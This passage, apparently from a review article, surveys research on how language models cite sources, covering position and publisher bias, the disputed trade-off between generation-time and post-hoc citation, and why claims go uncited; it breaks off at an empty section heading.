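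Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, intervened on models' internal activations, using activation patching to find the attention heads that matter when a model copies its answer from a document. They studied answers, not citation markers. In each model they studied, including Vicuna, Llama 3 and Phi-3, a few of these heads attended mainly to the exact words of the answer in the document. Using one such head's attention to locate the source was more accurate than asking the model to name it.

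If that holds for citation markers, a model can represent the right location internally and still write the wrong number. Basu and colleagues also found that the head still attended to the answer's place in the document when the model was answering from memory. High attention to a passage therefore suggests where the answer could have come from, but doesn't prove that the model took it from there.

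Wrong citation numbers are also hard to detect from a model's internal signals. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) recorded these signals at the citation number while two Llama models wrote reports from up to 15 documents. A larger model judged 93 of the 3-billion-parameter model's 301 citations to be wrong, and 107 of the 8-billion-parameter model's 572. In both models, the MLPs made larger changes at correct citations than at wrong ones. Researchers often link MLPs with stored knowledge, so this goes against the idea that wrong citations come simply from relying too much on memory.

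Other signals varied with model size. In the smaller model, correct citation numbers were more similar, in the model's internal representation, to the text that the heads were attending to, but this pattern was inconsistent in the larger model. Dassen and colleagues' best detector ranked a random wrong citation as more suspicious than a random correct one about 74% of the time, compared with 67% for a detector that used only the model's uncertainty about its tokens. On the larger model, about two thirds of the citations that the best detector flagged were correct.

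### Does an earlier document have an advantage?

Documents near the top of the input get more citations, but search engines put the most relevant documents first, so this could reflect relevance rather than position. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) separated the two. They had GPT-5.4 answer everyday questions by running its own web searches, each of which returned five pages. The model cited 85.1% of the pages ranked first and 42.8% of those ranked fifth.

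They then selected 113 pairs of pages that came from the same search and supported the same fact. They swapped the two pages, kept the rest of the conversation fixed, and had the model write the answer again. A page was 7.9 percentage points more likely to be cited when it came before its competitor, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In a separate set of 56 pairs, the difference was exactly zero. Most of the 42-point gap therefore probably reflects page quality, although many swaps moved a page less than the full distance from first to fifth.

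Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, reached a different result with a more artificial test. They gave six models two sources at a time and recorded which one the model cited first. Over 252,000 trials, relevance and position mattered most, according to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026). Much of the disagreement could be because the studies measured different outcomes. Selvam and Ghosh counted whether a page was cited anywhere in the answer. If a model cites both sources in the order it received them, position strongly affects which one is cited first, but both are still cited.

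Studies of how much each document influences the answer, whether or not the model cites it, also disagree. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) reports that the advantage of the first documents disappeared when the researchers shuffled the documents. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), the first piece of evidence still dominated after shuffling, contributing 59% of the total influence in Llama-3.1-8B on one type of question. The tasks were quite different, with short prompts that described the documents as ranked in the first study and conflicting evidence in the second. Newer models may also be less affected by document order, since *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, depended less on where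 the relevant document was.

Layout had a clearer effect than position in Selvam and Ghosh's experiment. They rewrote one page of each pair both as continuous prose and as text with headings and lists, keeping the facts the same. The structured version received 0.5 more citation markers per answer. The effect on whether the page was cited at all was smaller and uncertain (4.5 points, 95% interval −1.4 to 10.4). The headings and lists mainly added markers for pages the model was already citing.

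They also ran identical prompts a second time to measure how much of this is chance, and 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a given page changed. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of which source a model tends to cite.

### Names and labels

A source's name can affect whether a model picks it, even when the content stays the same. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of articles with equivalent content but different publishers' names, and asked them to choose the better one. Many of the models, especially the larger ones, had strong and consistent preferences, which varied by subject. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about medicine, but in only 19% when they were about computer vision. Telling the models to ignore the source mostly didn't work.

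*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that when sources contradict each other, models generally prefer information from governments to information from newspapers, and both to information from individuals. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a medical journal is a better source on medicine than a stranger's post. But these two experiments asked models to select an article or a fact, and their preferences may not carry over to choosing the number in a citation marker.

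Abolghasemi and colleagues tested the citation markers themselves by labelling each document as written by a human or a language model, then swapping the labels without changing the text. The table shows their results for human-written documents from Natural Questions. Each pair gives the percentage of citations that pointed to the document containing the answer, then the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

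| Model | Right document labelled human, others labelled AI | Right document labelled AI, others labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3 / 78.0 | 44.8 / 77.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4 / 80.8 | 45.7 / 78.4 |
| GPT-4 | 69.1 / 78.4 | 65.8 / 79.4 |

All three models cited the right document more reliably when it was labeled as human-written. For Llama, swapping the labels lowered citation precision by almost 12 points but answer accuracy by only 2.4 points.

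## How far measurements bear out the trade-off

The claim that generation-time citation is precise but leaves much uncited rests mainly on a 2025 comparison by Saxena and colleagues. Their tables support the claim about coverage, with reservations, since post-hoc methods usually scored higher on the measure the paper calls coverage. They don't support the claim about precision, because generation-time methods were more precise in only a third of the comparisons. Other groups have reported results both for and against the trade-off. Much of the disagreement comes from factors other than timing, such as whether the model had the sources in its context while writing, and whether the second pass added citations or removed bad ones.

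### The 2025 comparison

Saxena and colleagues presented their study in December 2025 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They tested eight methods, seven of which ran on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small open model. The methods were of four types, with one example of each type for each approach:

- Zero-shot prompting gives the model instructions, with no search step and no extra training.
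- Retrieval adds a search step that finds passages and ranks them before the model answers.
- Fine-tuning trains a model for the task. The generation-time example is LongCite-8B. The post-hoc example is CiteBART, a model trained to fill in references in scientific papers.
- "Advanced" methods combine several steps. The generation-time example is chain-of-thought citation, in which the model reasons in writing before it cites, and the post-hoc example is CEG.

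Li, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced CEG in *Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots* as a way to catch false statements. It works on a finished answer:

1. Split the answer into sentences.
2. Search a collection of short Wikipedia passages for each sentence.
3. Ask a language model whether the passages support the sentence. If they do, attach the citation, and if they don't, flag the sentence.
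4. Give the model its flagged sentences and the passages, ask for a new answer, and start again. Stop when every sentence passes or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

The fourth step changes the answer. If Saxena and colleagues kept this step, CEG could reach high coverage more easily than a method that must cite the draft unchanged, because CEG could replace an unsupported sentence with one that matches a passage it had already found.

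Of the four datasets, ALCE and LongBench-Cite (the LongCite paper's benchmark) consist mostly of questions that need a written answer. REASONS contains sentences from scientific papers, and the system has to supply the reference. FEVER contains short factual claims to check against Wikipedia.

Saxena and colleagues define precision as the share of citations that are correct, and recall as the share of ground-truth citations (those the dataset lists as correct) that the system finds. Their recall is therefore a form of source coverage and differs from ALCE's citation recall. Their other three measures are "citation correctness" (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), "coverage" (the proportion of ground-truth citations present in the response), and average time per item.

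The headline figures come from FEVER, where chain-of-thought citation had 100% precision and 27.2% coverage, while CEG had 82.7% precision and 74.4% coverage. On ALCE, the advanced post-hoc method had about twice the coverage of the generation-time method (75% against 37%) and twice the correctness (42% against 21%).

Two annotators from a university library also rated 100 outputs for each combination of method and dataset, and agreed closely (kappa = 0.873). An answer passed only if its cited evidence supported every claim. On average, 78% of post-hoc answers passed, compared with 69% of generation-time answers. On average, 37% of post-hoc citations and 41% of generation-time citations were fabricated or outside the reference set. These averages cover slightly different tests, because LongCite-8B ran only on ALCE and LongBench-Cite, and CiteBART only on REASONS, but they do not suggest that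 generation-time citations are more accurate.

### Twelve matched pairs

Comparing methods of the same type on the same dataset tests the claim more fairly. The fine-tuned models have no dataset in common, so the comparison covers the other three types on four datasets, or twelve pairs. Each cell gives the generation-time score, then the post-hoc score, in per cent.

| Dataset | Type | Precision | Coverage | Recall |
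|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Zero-shot | 15.6 / 100.0 | 27.4 / 78.4 | 11.1 / 78.7 |
| ALCE | Retrieval | 42.2 / 44.1 | 34.0 / 62.0 | 25.7 / 27.7 |
| ALCE | Advanced | 23.9 / 62.6 | 37.2 / 74.8 | 18.0 / 31.8 |
| LongBench-Cite | Zero-shot | 12.7 / 56.9 | 11.2 / 5.8 | 8.1 / 2.1 |
| LongBench-Cite | Retrieval | 16.3 / 9.8 | 57.7 / 78.0 | 17.1 / 8.8 |
| LongBench-Cite | Advanced | 15.5 / 43.5 | 65.2 / 78.2 | 10.1 / 6.6 |
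| REASONS | Zero-shot | 1.5 / 2.7 | 95.4 / 94.6 | 2.0 / 3.2 |
| REASONS | Retrieval | 26.8 / 26.9 | 80.2 / 81.4 | 29.8 / 27.6 |
| REASONS | Advanced | 24.4 / 24.1 | 97.0 / 98.9 | 30.6 / 28.0 |
| FEVER | Zero-shot | 28.7 / 34.4 | 50.2 / 75.2 | 25.8 / 15.3 |
| FEVER | Retrieval | 78.1 / 71.7 | 70.2 / 75.4 | 75.7 / 63.0 |
| FEVER | Advanced | 100.0 / 82.7 | 27.2 / 74.4 | 88.1 / 71.3 |

Post-hoc citation has higher coverage in 10 of the 12 pairs. Generation-time citation has higher precision in only 4, and in one of those, on REASONS, it leads by 0.3 points. Average precision across the pairs is 47% for post-hoc citation and 32% for generation-time citation.

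Generation-time citation has higher precision and lower coverage than post-hoc citation, as the claim predicts, in four of the twelve pairs. In six others, post-hoc citation is higher on both measures, so there is no trade-off. In the remaining two, post-hoc citation has higher precision and lower coverage, which is the opposite of the claim.

Chain-of-thought citation also accounts for much of the FEVER result. With plain retrieval on the same dataset, generation-time citation leads by 6 points on precision and trails by 5 on coverage. Switching from plain retrieval to chain-of-thought citation raises precision by 22 points and lowers coverage by 43. Both methods cite at generation time, so timing can't explain the drop in coverage.

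### The trouble with "coverage"

Under Saxena and colleagues' definitions, recall and coverage should be nearly equal. But chain-of-thought citation on FEVER has a recall of 88.1% and a coverage of 27.2%. The recall figure doesn't look like a misprint, since the correctness score of 93.7% is the harmonic mean of 88.1% and 100%. On REASONS, zero-shot generation-time citation has a recall of 2.0% and a coverage of 95.4%, though a system that found only 2% of the right citations could hardly produce a response containing 95% of them.

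The most likely explanation is that coverage is closer to a citation rate. That would fit REASONS, where the model has to rewrite a sentence with a citation in it, so nearly every output has one, right or wrong. This is a guess, though, and a caption in the paper calls the measure "entailed coverage", which suggests that it involved some check for support.

If coverage is a citation rate, post-hoc methods have a built-in advantage, because a pass that attaches a source to every sentence in a draft will produce a high rate even if it chooses the sources badly. The FEVER result would then be a case of precise but sparse citing, in which chain-of-thought citation cited a source for about a quarter of the claims and was always right, with recall calculated over that quarter alone. If recall instead covers all the claims, chain-of-thought citation found 88% of the right sources while CEG found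 71%, and the paper's main example of low coverage no longer shows low coverage.

Using recall, which has a clearer meaning than coverage, also changes the overall count. Generation-time citation has the higher recall in 8 of the 12 pairs, so it usually found more of the right sources. The only remaining support for the coverage half of the trade-off is that post-hoc methods scored higher on coverage as the paper computed it, which probably means they left less uncited.

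### Uneven conditions

The zero-shot pairs are weak evidence about timing. The post-hoc prompt tells the model to answer the question and then insert citations, but the model returns the answer and its markers in a single output, which is generation-time citation by the paper's own definition. The two prompts also differ in their requirements. The generation-time prompt restricts the model to numbered context sentences and requires a citation for every factual claim. The post-hoc prompt mentions no context and has no such requirement, and its example gives the URL of a Wikipedia article as the source.

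This "post-hoc" prompt produced the strangest number in the tables, a precision of 100% on ALCE that fell to 44.1% with retrieval. A model of this size is unlikely to cite perfectly without retrieval and then lose more than half its precision with it, so the 100% score probably reflects how the researchers prepared or scored that run. The drop also conflicts with their finding that retrieval improves citation in both approaches on every dataset, though that finding mostly holds elsewhere. On FEVER, for example, retrieval raised the correctness of generation-time citation from 27% to 77%, a far larger effect than any difference due to timing on that dataset.

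Excluding the zero-shot pairs leaves eight. Post-hoc citation has higher coverage in all eight, which slightly strengthens the case for the coverage half of the trade-off. Each approach has higher precision in four.

Saxena and colleagues also had to adapt each dataset to the approach it wasn't made for. For REASONS, they gave the generation-time methods a list of candidate titles and had them rewrite the sentence with a citation. For FEVER, the generation-time methods wrote out the claim with a citation, while the post-hoc methods attached a citation to the fixed claim. In both cases the output is about one sentence long. Generation-time citation is supposedly at a disadvantage because the model can't see the rest of its answer, but that matters little when the answer is so short. FEVER is therefore a poor test of this effect, even though it supplies the most quoted figures.

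### When both approaches read the same document

Several groups compared the approaches in 2023 and 2024. Their results are now of historical interest because the models they tested are several generations old, but some of the studies had cleaner designs.

Zhang and colleagues ran such a comparison in 2024 while looking for a way to produce LongCite's training data. They used the large model GLM-4 throughout. In the one-pass versions, it wrote the answer and citations together. In the post-hoc versions, it wrote an answer with the whole document in view, then added citations without changing the text. The model looked for evidence either in the whole document or in pieces a search step had picked out, and it cited either fixed 128-token chunks or individual sentences.

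| Evidence from | Unit cited | Citation F1, one pass | Citation F1, post-hoc | Answer correctness kept, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | Chunks | 51.6 | 47.3 | 95% |
| Whole document | Sentences | 65.4 | 57.3 | 95% |
| Retrieved pieces | Chunks | 72.5 | 63.8 | 87% |
| Retrieved pieces | Sentences | 79.1 | 62.8 | 79% |

The last column shows GPT-4o's rating of the answer, with citation markers removed, as a percentage of the rating GLM-4 got when it answered without citing. This percentage is 100% by design for post-hoc citation.

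One-pass citation had the higher F1 in all four comparisons. When the results are split by the benchmark's five groups of questions, it scored higher in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was citing chunks from the whole document on GovReport, where the task is to summarise a government report. However, an elaborate post-hoc pipeline that first cited chunks and then picked sentences from them reached an F1 of 65.8, about the same as one-pass citation from the whole document.

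Citing while writing also made the answers worse. In the whole-document rows, GLM-4 lost 5% of its correctness on average, and on a set of 50 real user queries its rating fell from 79.8 to 69.4. Among the seven existing models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the loss ranged from 14% for Llama 3.1 8B to 1% for Claude 3 Sonnet. The losses in the bottom rows are larger partly because the one-pass model wrote its answer from the retrieved pieces alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore found a trade-off between good citations and good answers. Their comparison gives only F1 for each strategy, so it can't show whether the post-hoc versions lost on precision or on recall.

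Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024) made a similar comparison in *Attribute or Abstain*, using five models and six tasks on long documents. In the post-hoc version, a separate search program looked for evidence after the model answered. The table gives the average score for evidence quality.

| Model | One step | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 48.3 |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 68.3 | 57.2 |
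| Mistral 7B | 26.3 | 46.2 |
| Longchat 7B | 10.5 | 40.5 |

The larger models and the fine-tuned one did better when citing as they wrote. The two small prompted models did much worse, and on GovReport the evidence Mistral cited supported none of its sentences. Buchmann and colleagues attribute this to small models failing to follow the citation instructions. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the 2025 study, is close in size to these two small models.

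The averages combine two different measures. On three tasks, the score is an F1 that compares the cited evidence with what annotators had marked, so citing extra evidence lowers it. For the three better models, one-step citation scored higher in all nine comparisons on these tasks. On the other three tasks, the score is citation recall, and post-hoc citation scored higher in six of nine comparisons.

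One-step citation was more exact and post-hoc citation more complete, which looks like the claimed trade-off, but a simple design choice could account for much of the difference. The search program always returned two pieces of evidence per statement, or five on one task, so every statement received some. On one of the F1 tasks, the annotators had marked only 1.1 pieces per item on average, so the second piece was nearly always wrong.

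Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Buchmann and colleagues found that citing in one step barely harmed the answers. For the three better models, answer quality was within a point of that with post-hoc citation. Five of their six tasks need only a short statement or a label, so citing had less opportunity to lower answer quality.

### When the model writes without sources

Post-hoc citation is harder if the model wrote the answer from memory. In the 2023 ALCE experiments, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% and a precision of 72.5% on ASQA when it cited while reading five passages. When it wrote answers from memory and a program added the citations afterwards, both figures were 26.7%. Gao and colleagues limited that program to one passage per sentence, chosen from the 100 that the search had returned for the question.

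In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) studied how closely answers follow their sources. They had 31 trained annotators check seven systems' answers to 480 queries, and found low citation recall, which they call coverage, in systems that add citations after writing an answer.

One system, in which GPT-4 answered from memory and a Google service then looked for sources, had a recall of 43.4%. Google's Gemini, the only deployed product in the test, had a recall of 15.0%. The researchers collected Gemini's citations in August and September 2024 through a button that double-checks a finished response, and they describe at least some of them as post-hoc.

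Most of the failures were sentences with no citation. Worledge and colleagues counted 1,157 unsupported sentences out of 1,391 for Gemini, and 84% of those were uncited, which implies that only about 30% of Gemini's sentences had citations. The same calculation gives about 62% for GPT-4 with the Google service. Gemini's citations were fairly accurate, with 28 clear errors in a sample of 244. Accurate but sparse citation is the pattern the trade-off attributes to models that cite while generating, but Gemini shows it despite adding at least some of its citations afterwards.

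Another of their systems shows that citing after writing wasn't the problem. GPT-4 first wrote an answer made up of quotations from the sources, then condensed it into ordinary prose, and a separate prompt matched each sentence to the quotations. This too is post-hoc citation in its timing, yet about 85% of the sentences had full support and at least 95% of the citations were precise. The answer was written from known sources, so the last step only had to match each sentence to material already used.

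Writing from memory doesn't always lead to bad citations. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o answer yes-or-no biomedical questions, with an explanation, without giving it any documents. A search model then attached three documents to each statement, drawn from a collection of 24.6 million in PubMed, a database of medical research. Citation recall was 79.7% and precision 81.0%, counting partial support towards precision. With Llama 3 8B as the writer, the figures were 60.9% and 53.9%. Unlike the ALCE setup, *MedCite* searched a huge specialist collection afresh for every statement, and it attached more documents to each. Either difference could explain much of the improvement.

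### Comparisons from 2026

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) made a more recent comparison in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*. One version had Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, cite documents and quote from them as it wrote. Another had it answer first and then used a search program to find the evidence. (They also use the label "posthoc" for a third version, in which the model cites as it writes and a program repairs inaccurate quotations. That is generation-time citation with a correction step.)

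The researchers scored the cited documents by F1 against a reference list. Citing after writing scored higher than citing while writing on all three datasets, with 93.7 against 18.2 on ASQA, 82.5 against 42.2 on ExpertQA and 47.4 against 36.6 on BioASQ. This supports the coverage half of the claim, since models that cited while writing tended to name one or two documents and ignore the rest. But after filtering, the ASQA questions had only 1.6 documents each on average, so a program that attaches evidence to every sentence had little chance of citing a wrong one. On BioASQ, which had five documents per question, Qwen3-8B scored 58.1 while citing as it wrote, higher than Gemma scored with either method.

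The passages Gemma quoted itself were closer in meaning to the claims than the ones the search program attached (a similarity of 63.6 against 42.9 on ASQA). Yeginbergen and colleagues are rightly cautious about treating this as support for the precision half of the trade-off, because a model that writes a claim and its quotation together will tend to make them sound alike whether or not the quotation proves the claim.

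A second pass can also lower coverage. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested three ways to repair finished research briefs on 63 tasks. The repairs dropped claims with weak support or gave them different citations. Precision rose from 69.8% in the draft to between 75% and 77%, while the share of reference papers cited fell from 38.5% to between 27% and 30%. This is the reverse of what one would expect from the 2025 study. A pass that looks for uncited sentences should have the opposite effect, so knowing only that a method is post-hoc is little help in predicting whether precision or coverage will rise.

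The model also makes a large difference. In 2024, Qian and colleagues had several models cite sources as they answered ASQA questions, and scored them by ALCE's rules. Under those rules, precision well above recall is a sign of uncited sentences. Llama 2 7B had a precision of 33.5% and a recall of 19.8%. Llama 3 8B, one generation later, had a precision of 64.8% and a recall of 67.4%, so its precision no longer exceeded its recall. The 2025 study used a single small model for nearly all its tests, whereas in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 cited a source for at least about 98% of the clinical claims they made.

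## Why claims and sources go uncited

Researchers have suggested several reasons why a model that cites as it writes would leave things uncited, and their results point to others. Five are worth testing:

- The model cites a claim only when a source seems to support it strongly.
- The model can't go back and add a marker to a sentence it has finished.
- Once the model has one good source for a claim, it stops looking for more.
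- The search step didn't find the right sources.
- The model gets the format of its markers wrong, or runs out of room for them.

Not all of these would produce a trade-off. A model that runs out of room, for example, loses citations without gaining any precision.

### Citing only when support looks strong

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, and the best available source for each supports it with probability 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.20, respectively. The model gives one citation to each claim whose probability reaches some threshold and leaves the rest uncited.

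| Threshold | Citation rate | Expected precision | Expected citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| None (cite everything) | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

At a threshold of 0.90, the model cites four claims, and on average 3.75 of those citations are good. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 adds four citations, of which 2.6 should be good. Citing the last two claims as well adds an average of 0.55 good citations and 1.45 bad ones, so recall still rises while precision falls. The same model with the same sources can look precise or thorough depending only on its threshold.

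Changing the threshold moves the model along a curve of precision against citation rate. Better sources, or a model that reads them better, would raise the whole curve. If better sources halved each claim's chance of lacking support, so that 0.80 became 0.90 and 0.20 became 0.60, citing everything would give a precision of about 0.85. The original model couldn't reach that even with two claims left uncited. When a new method raises precision and lowers the citation rate, it may only have raised the threshold.

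The trade-off also depends on the model identifying doubtful citations better than chance. If it chose at random which claims to leave uncited, expected precision would be 0.69 at every citation rate. So if the threshold account is right, uncited claims should have weaker support than cited ones, and pushing a model to cite more should lower its precision.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran an experiment in *Cited but Unused* that bears on the first prediction. They gave six open models ASQA questions with five passages each and picked out answers containing a value, such as a date, that also appeared in the passages. They then replaced that value with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. A model that still gave the original value was answering from memory, since no passage contained it any longer. The table shows how many claims of each kind carried a citation.

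| Model | Claims from memory | Claims from the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 of 6 (17%) | 58 of 491 (12%) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12 of 27 (44%) | 206 of 388 (53%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 of 38 (95%) | 392 of 417 (94%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35 of 35 (100%) | 373 of 390 (96%) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50 of 56 (89%) | 209 of 224 (93%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 of 70 (94%) | 362 of 371 (98%) |

A citation threshold based on real support would have left nearly all the claims made from memory uncited, but the four larger models cited them about as often as other claims.

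The four models could still have been applying a threshold to something cruder, such as whether names match. The edited passages were about the right people and events, so they would have passed a check for matching names like the one van Dort and Heuss found. But a threshold on matching names would add little precision, since it barely separates good citations from bad ones. When van Dort and Heuss turned citing up, correct and spurious citations rose together. The four models also cited almost everything, as they were prompted to, so we can't learn much from the experiment about models that cite sparingly.

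Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked at the uncited claims themselves. They studied deep research systems, in which several language models search the web, take notes, and pass them to an "orchestrator" model that assembles a long cited report. For each sentence that needed a citation and lacked adequate support, they traced which model had introduced the problem and sorted the error into one of four types:

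- Nothing in the model's input supported the sentence.
- The input supported it, but that part of the input had no source attached.
- The input supported it and gave a source, but the model wrote no citation.
- The model cited something, but left out a source that the sentence needed.

In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 85% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, and 48% of the orchestrator's errors were of the third type. In one case, the orchestrator had a note that Berkshire Hathaway would keep most of its major holdings regardless of price, with a link to the company's 1992 shareholder letter. It paraphrased the note but dropped the link. The note supported the report's sentence almost word for word, so weak support can't explain the missing citation.

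Hirsch and colleagues then added one sentence to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." Dropped citations fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. Over 50 questions, the system's citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, and its precision rose from 87.6% to 91.0%. If the orchestrator had been applying a threshold for when to cite, citing more completely should have lowered its precision.

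The standard errors are 2 to 4 points, though, so chance could account for much of either gain. Other citation problems grew from 22% to 47% of the orchestrator's errors, which suggests that some sentences went from having no citation to having an incomplete one.

Developers can build a threshold for citing into a system. In *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) describe their entry in a contest to write fact-checking articles from supplied web pages. Their system filled in templates designed to cite every page, and it cited 99.6% of them, more than any other team. A small language model acting as judge accepted only about 30% of its citations, compared with 67% for the winning entry. Galat and Rizoiu suspect that the winners dropped doubtful citations, but didn't test this. The overall scores are consistent with their suspicion, since they imply that the winning entry cited at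 most about 84% of the pages.

A model might also leave claims uncited because of their subject. In Ando and Harada's experiment, some models marked sentences containing people's names as needing a citation up to a fifth less often than humans did. A model that did the same while writing would leave well-supported claims about people uncited, even though citing them would not lower precision.

### No way back to a finished sentence

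Saxena and colleagues describe a model that cites while it writes as basing each decision on the text so far and any retrieved evidence. At the end of a sentence, it therefore has what it needs to judge whether a document supports that sentence. It lacks only the later text and the chance to correct a mistake.

Random omissions can add up over many claims. In the earlier example, a model sampling at a temperature of 0.5 left out the citation about 12% of the time, even though the opening bracket had the higher score. Over ten such claims, it would miss 1.2 citations on average and cite all ten only 28% of the time. A second pass could restore the missing markers, which would raise the citation rate with no loss of precision because the omissions are random.

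Not having the later text seems less likely to do much damage. If it did, long answers should suffer most, but outside the zero-shot pairs, Saxena and colleagues found the largest gap in coverage on FEVER, whose outputs are one sentence long.

Some claims also look uncited because the model cites once at the end of a passage instead of after each claim. The main scoring rule in *Verifiable by Construction* counts a citation only for the claim just before it, and by that rule GPT-4.1-mini cited just under half of its clinical claims. The figure rose to 86.3% when a citation could cover up to five preceding claims, as long as no other citation came in between. A reader might accept one citation for several claims, although it's then unclear which of them the source supports.

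If the lack of a second chance were the main problem, letting a model revise its report should help. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested this with several deep research agents, and citing mostly got worse:

- When Sonar, Perplexity's agent, reflected on its reports and rewrote them, 68% of the new versions had no citations at all.
- OpenAI's agent lost 11.2 citations and 7.0 supported claims per report on average.
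- A third agent, LC ODR, added claims when it reflected on its draft, but the number of supported claims didn't keep pace.
- A fourth, DR Tulu, stayed fairly stable.

These results suggest that a model won't notice and repair its omissions just because it has the chance. But the agents were rewriting a whole report, which presumably meant generating every citation marker again from left to right, so the results don't count against a second pass that keeps the text fixed and looks only for missing citations.

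### Stopping at one good source

If an answer makes five claims and the reference list has three suitable sources for each, a model that cites one source per claim has a citation rate, precision and citation recall of 100%, but source coverage of only 33%. Citing only one of several suitable sources can therefore explain missing sources, but not uncited claims.

Developers often ask models to stop adding citations early. The ALCE prompt instructs the model to cite only as many documents as it needs, and the scoring rule can lower a system's precision when it cites a second source for the same point.

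The models that Yeginbergen and colleagues tested often cited only one or two documents. On the biomedical questions, 81.8% of citations pointed to the first two of the five documents, where an even spread would give 40%. The researchers connect this to a known tendency of models to overlook material in the middle of a long input. But the same pattern would appear if the first two documents were enough to answer the question and the model didn't need to cite the rest. Shuffling the documents wouldn't show which explanation is right, since both predict more citations for whichever documents come first. A better test would put the only document containing a necessary fact in fourth or fifth place.

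Models don't always stop citing early. In pilot runs for *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), the researchers showed models 30 papers at a time with no limit on the number of references, and the models cited 22 to 27 of them. Literature reviews normally have long reference lists, while a sentence in a short answer usually needs only one source. The models seem to be following the conventions of the task. If so, a developer who wants more sources could ask for them.

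### Sources the search never found

A model can't cite a document that isn't in its input. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Vinay Kumar Chaganti measured how much this matters for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model running on a laptop. Each of the 63 tasks used a recent machine-learning paper's title and abstract as the question, and the papers it cited (17.7 on average) as the reference list. The model wrote a short research brief from what a search step found in a fixed collection of 1,062 documents. The collection included every paper on the reference lists, so if a brief left one out, the cause must have been the search or the model.

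Chaganti calls the share of listed papers that the model cited "citation recall". It is source coverage in the terms used here, and it splits into two factors:

source coverage = (listed papers found / all listed papers) × (listed papers cited / listed papers found)

The search found 43.2% of the listed papers, and the model cited 91% to 93% of those, so source coverage was about 40%. If the model had cited every listed paper the search found, coverage would have risen only to 43%. For this system, at least, nearly all the missing sources were missing because the search didn't find them. The high share of found papers that the model cited is also more evidence against a general habit of stopping at one source.

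But better search might help less than the formula suggests. When Chaganti gave the model the listed papers directly, it cited only 60% to 63% of them. Based on the averages, the model cited an estimated 10 or 11 different papers per brief in both conditions. Something other than the search must have capped the number, perhaps the length of the brief or a limit on how many papers went into the prompt.

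Giving the model the right papers did not reduce the share of uncited sentences either. Between 51% and 58% of sentences had no citation when the model worked from search results, compared with 58% to 64% when it had the listed papers. These counts include introductions and transitions, which may not need a citation. In this study, the search limited which sources the model cited, but not how many of its sentences went uncited.

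The study also has examples of both raising the curve and moving along it. Showing the model 1,500 characters of each search result instead of 400 raised the curve. The share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 45% to 58%, while source coverage stayed at about 40%. A second automatic judge found a similar improvement in support. The model also made slightly more cited claims per brief (20.7, up from 19.2).

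The repairs to finished briefs mentioned earlier worked differently. Chaganti tried three of them on shorter briefs. When a checking program found a claim unsupported, "gate" dropped it, "revise" rewrote it, and "reattribute" gave it a new citation. In the table, precision is the percentage of cited papers that are on the reference list, and support is the percentage of cited claims that their source supports.

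| Measure | Draft | Gate | Revise | Reattribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 69.8 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 76.5 |
| Source coverage | 38.5 | 26.7 | 29.9 | 27.5 |
| Support | 43.7 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| Coverage × support | 16.8 | 18.4 | 19.7 | 18.5 |

All three repairs raised precision and support but lowered source coverage, as a higher threshold would. Calculating roughly from these averages, gating removed about half of the cited papers that weren't on the list and 31% of those that were, so the checking program was better than chance at finding bad citations but also removed many good ones. Chaganti concludes that no repair beats the draft on the product of coverage and support, although all three score slightly higher than the draft.

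These numbers come from one small model, one random seed and one field of research. A paper's own reference list is also a strict standard, since another set of papers might answer the question just as well. The split into two factors holds for any system that cites only what its search step found, but the 43.2% depends on the search method and the collection searched.

Models that receive the same documents can still cite different shares of their claims, and search can't explain those differences. In *Verifiable by Construction*, fourteen models answered from identical sections of medical guidelines. Three small models cited 50% to 75% of their claims, while the other eleven cited more than 92%.

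### Broken markers and short outputs

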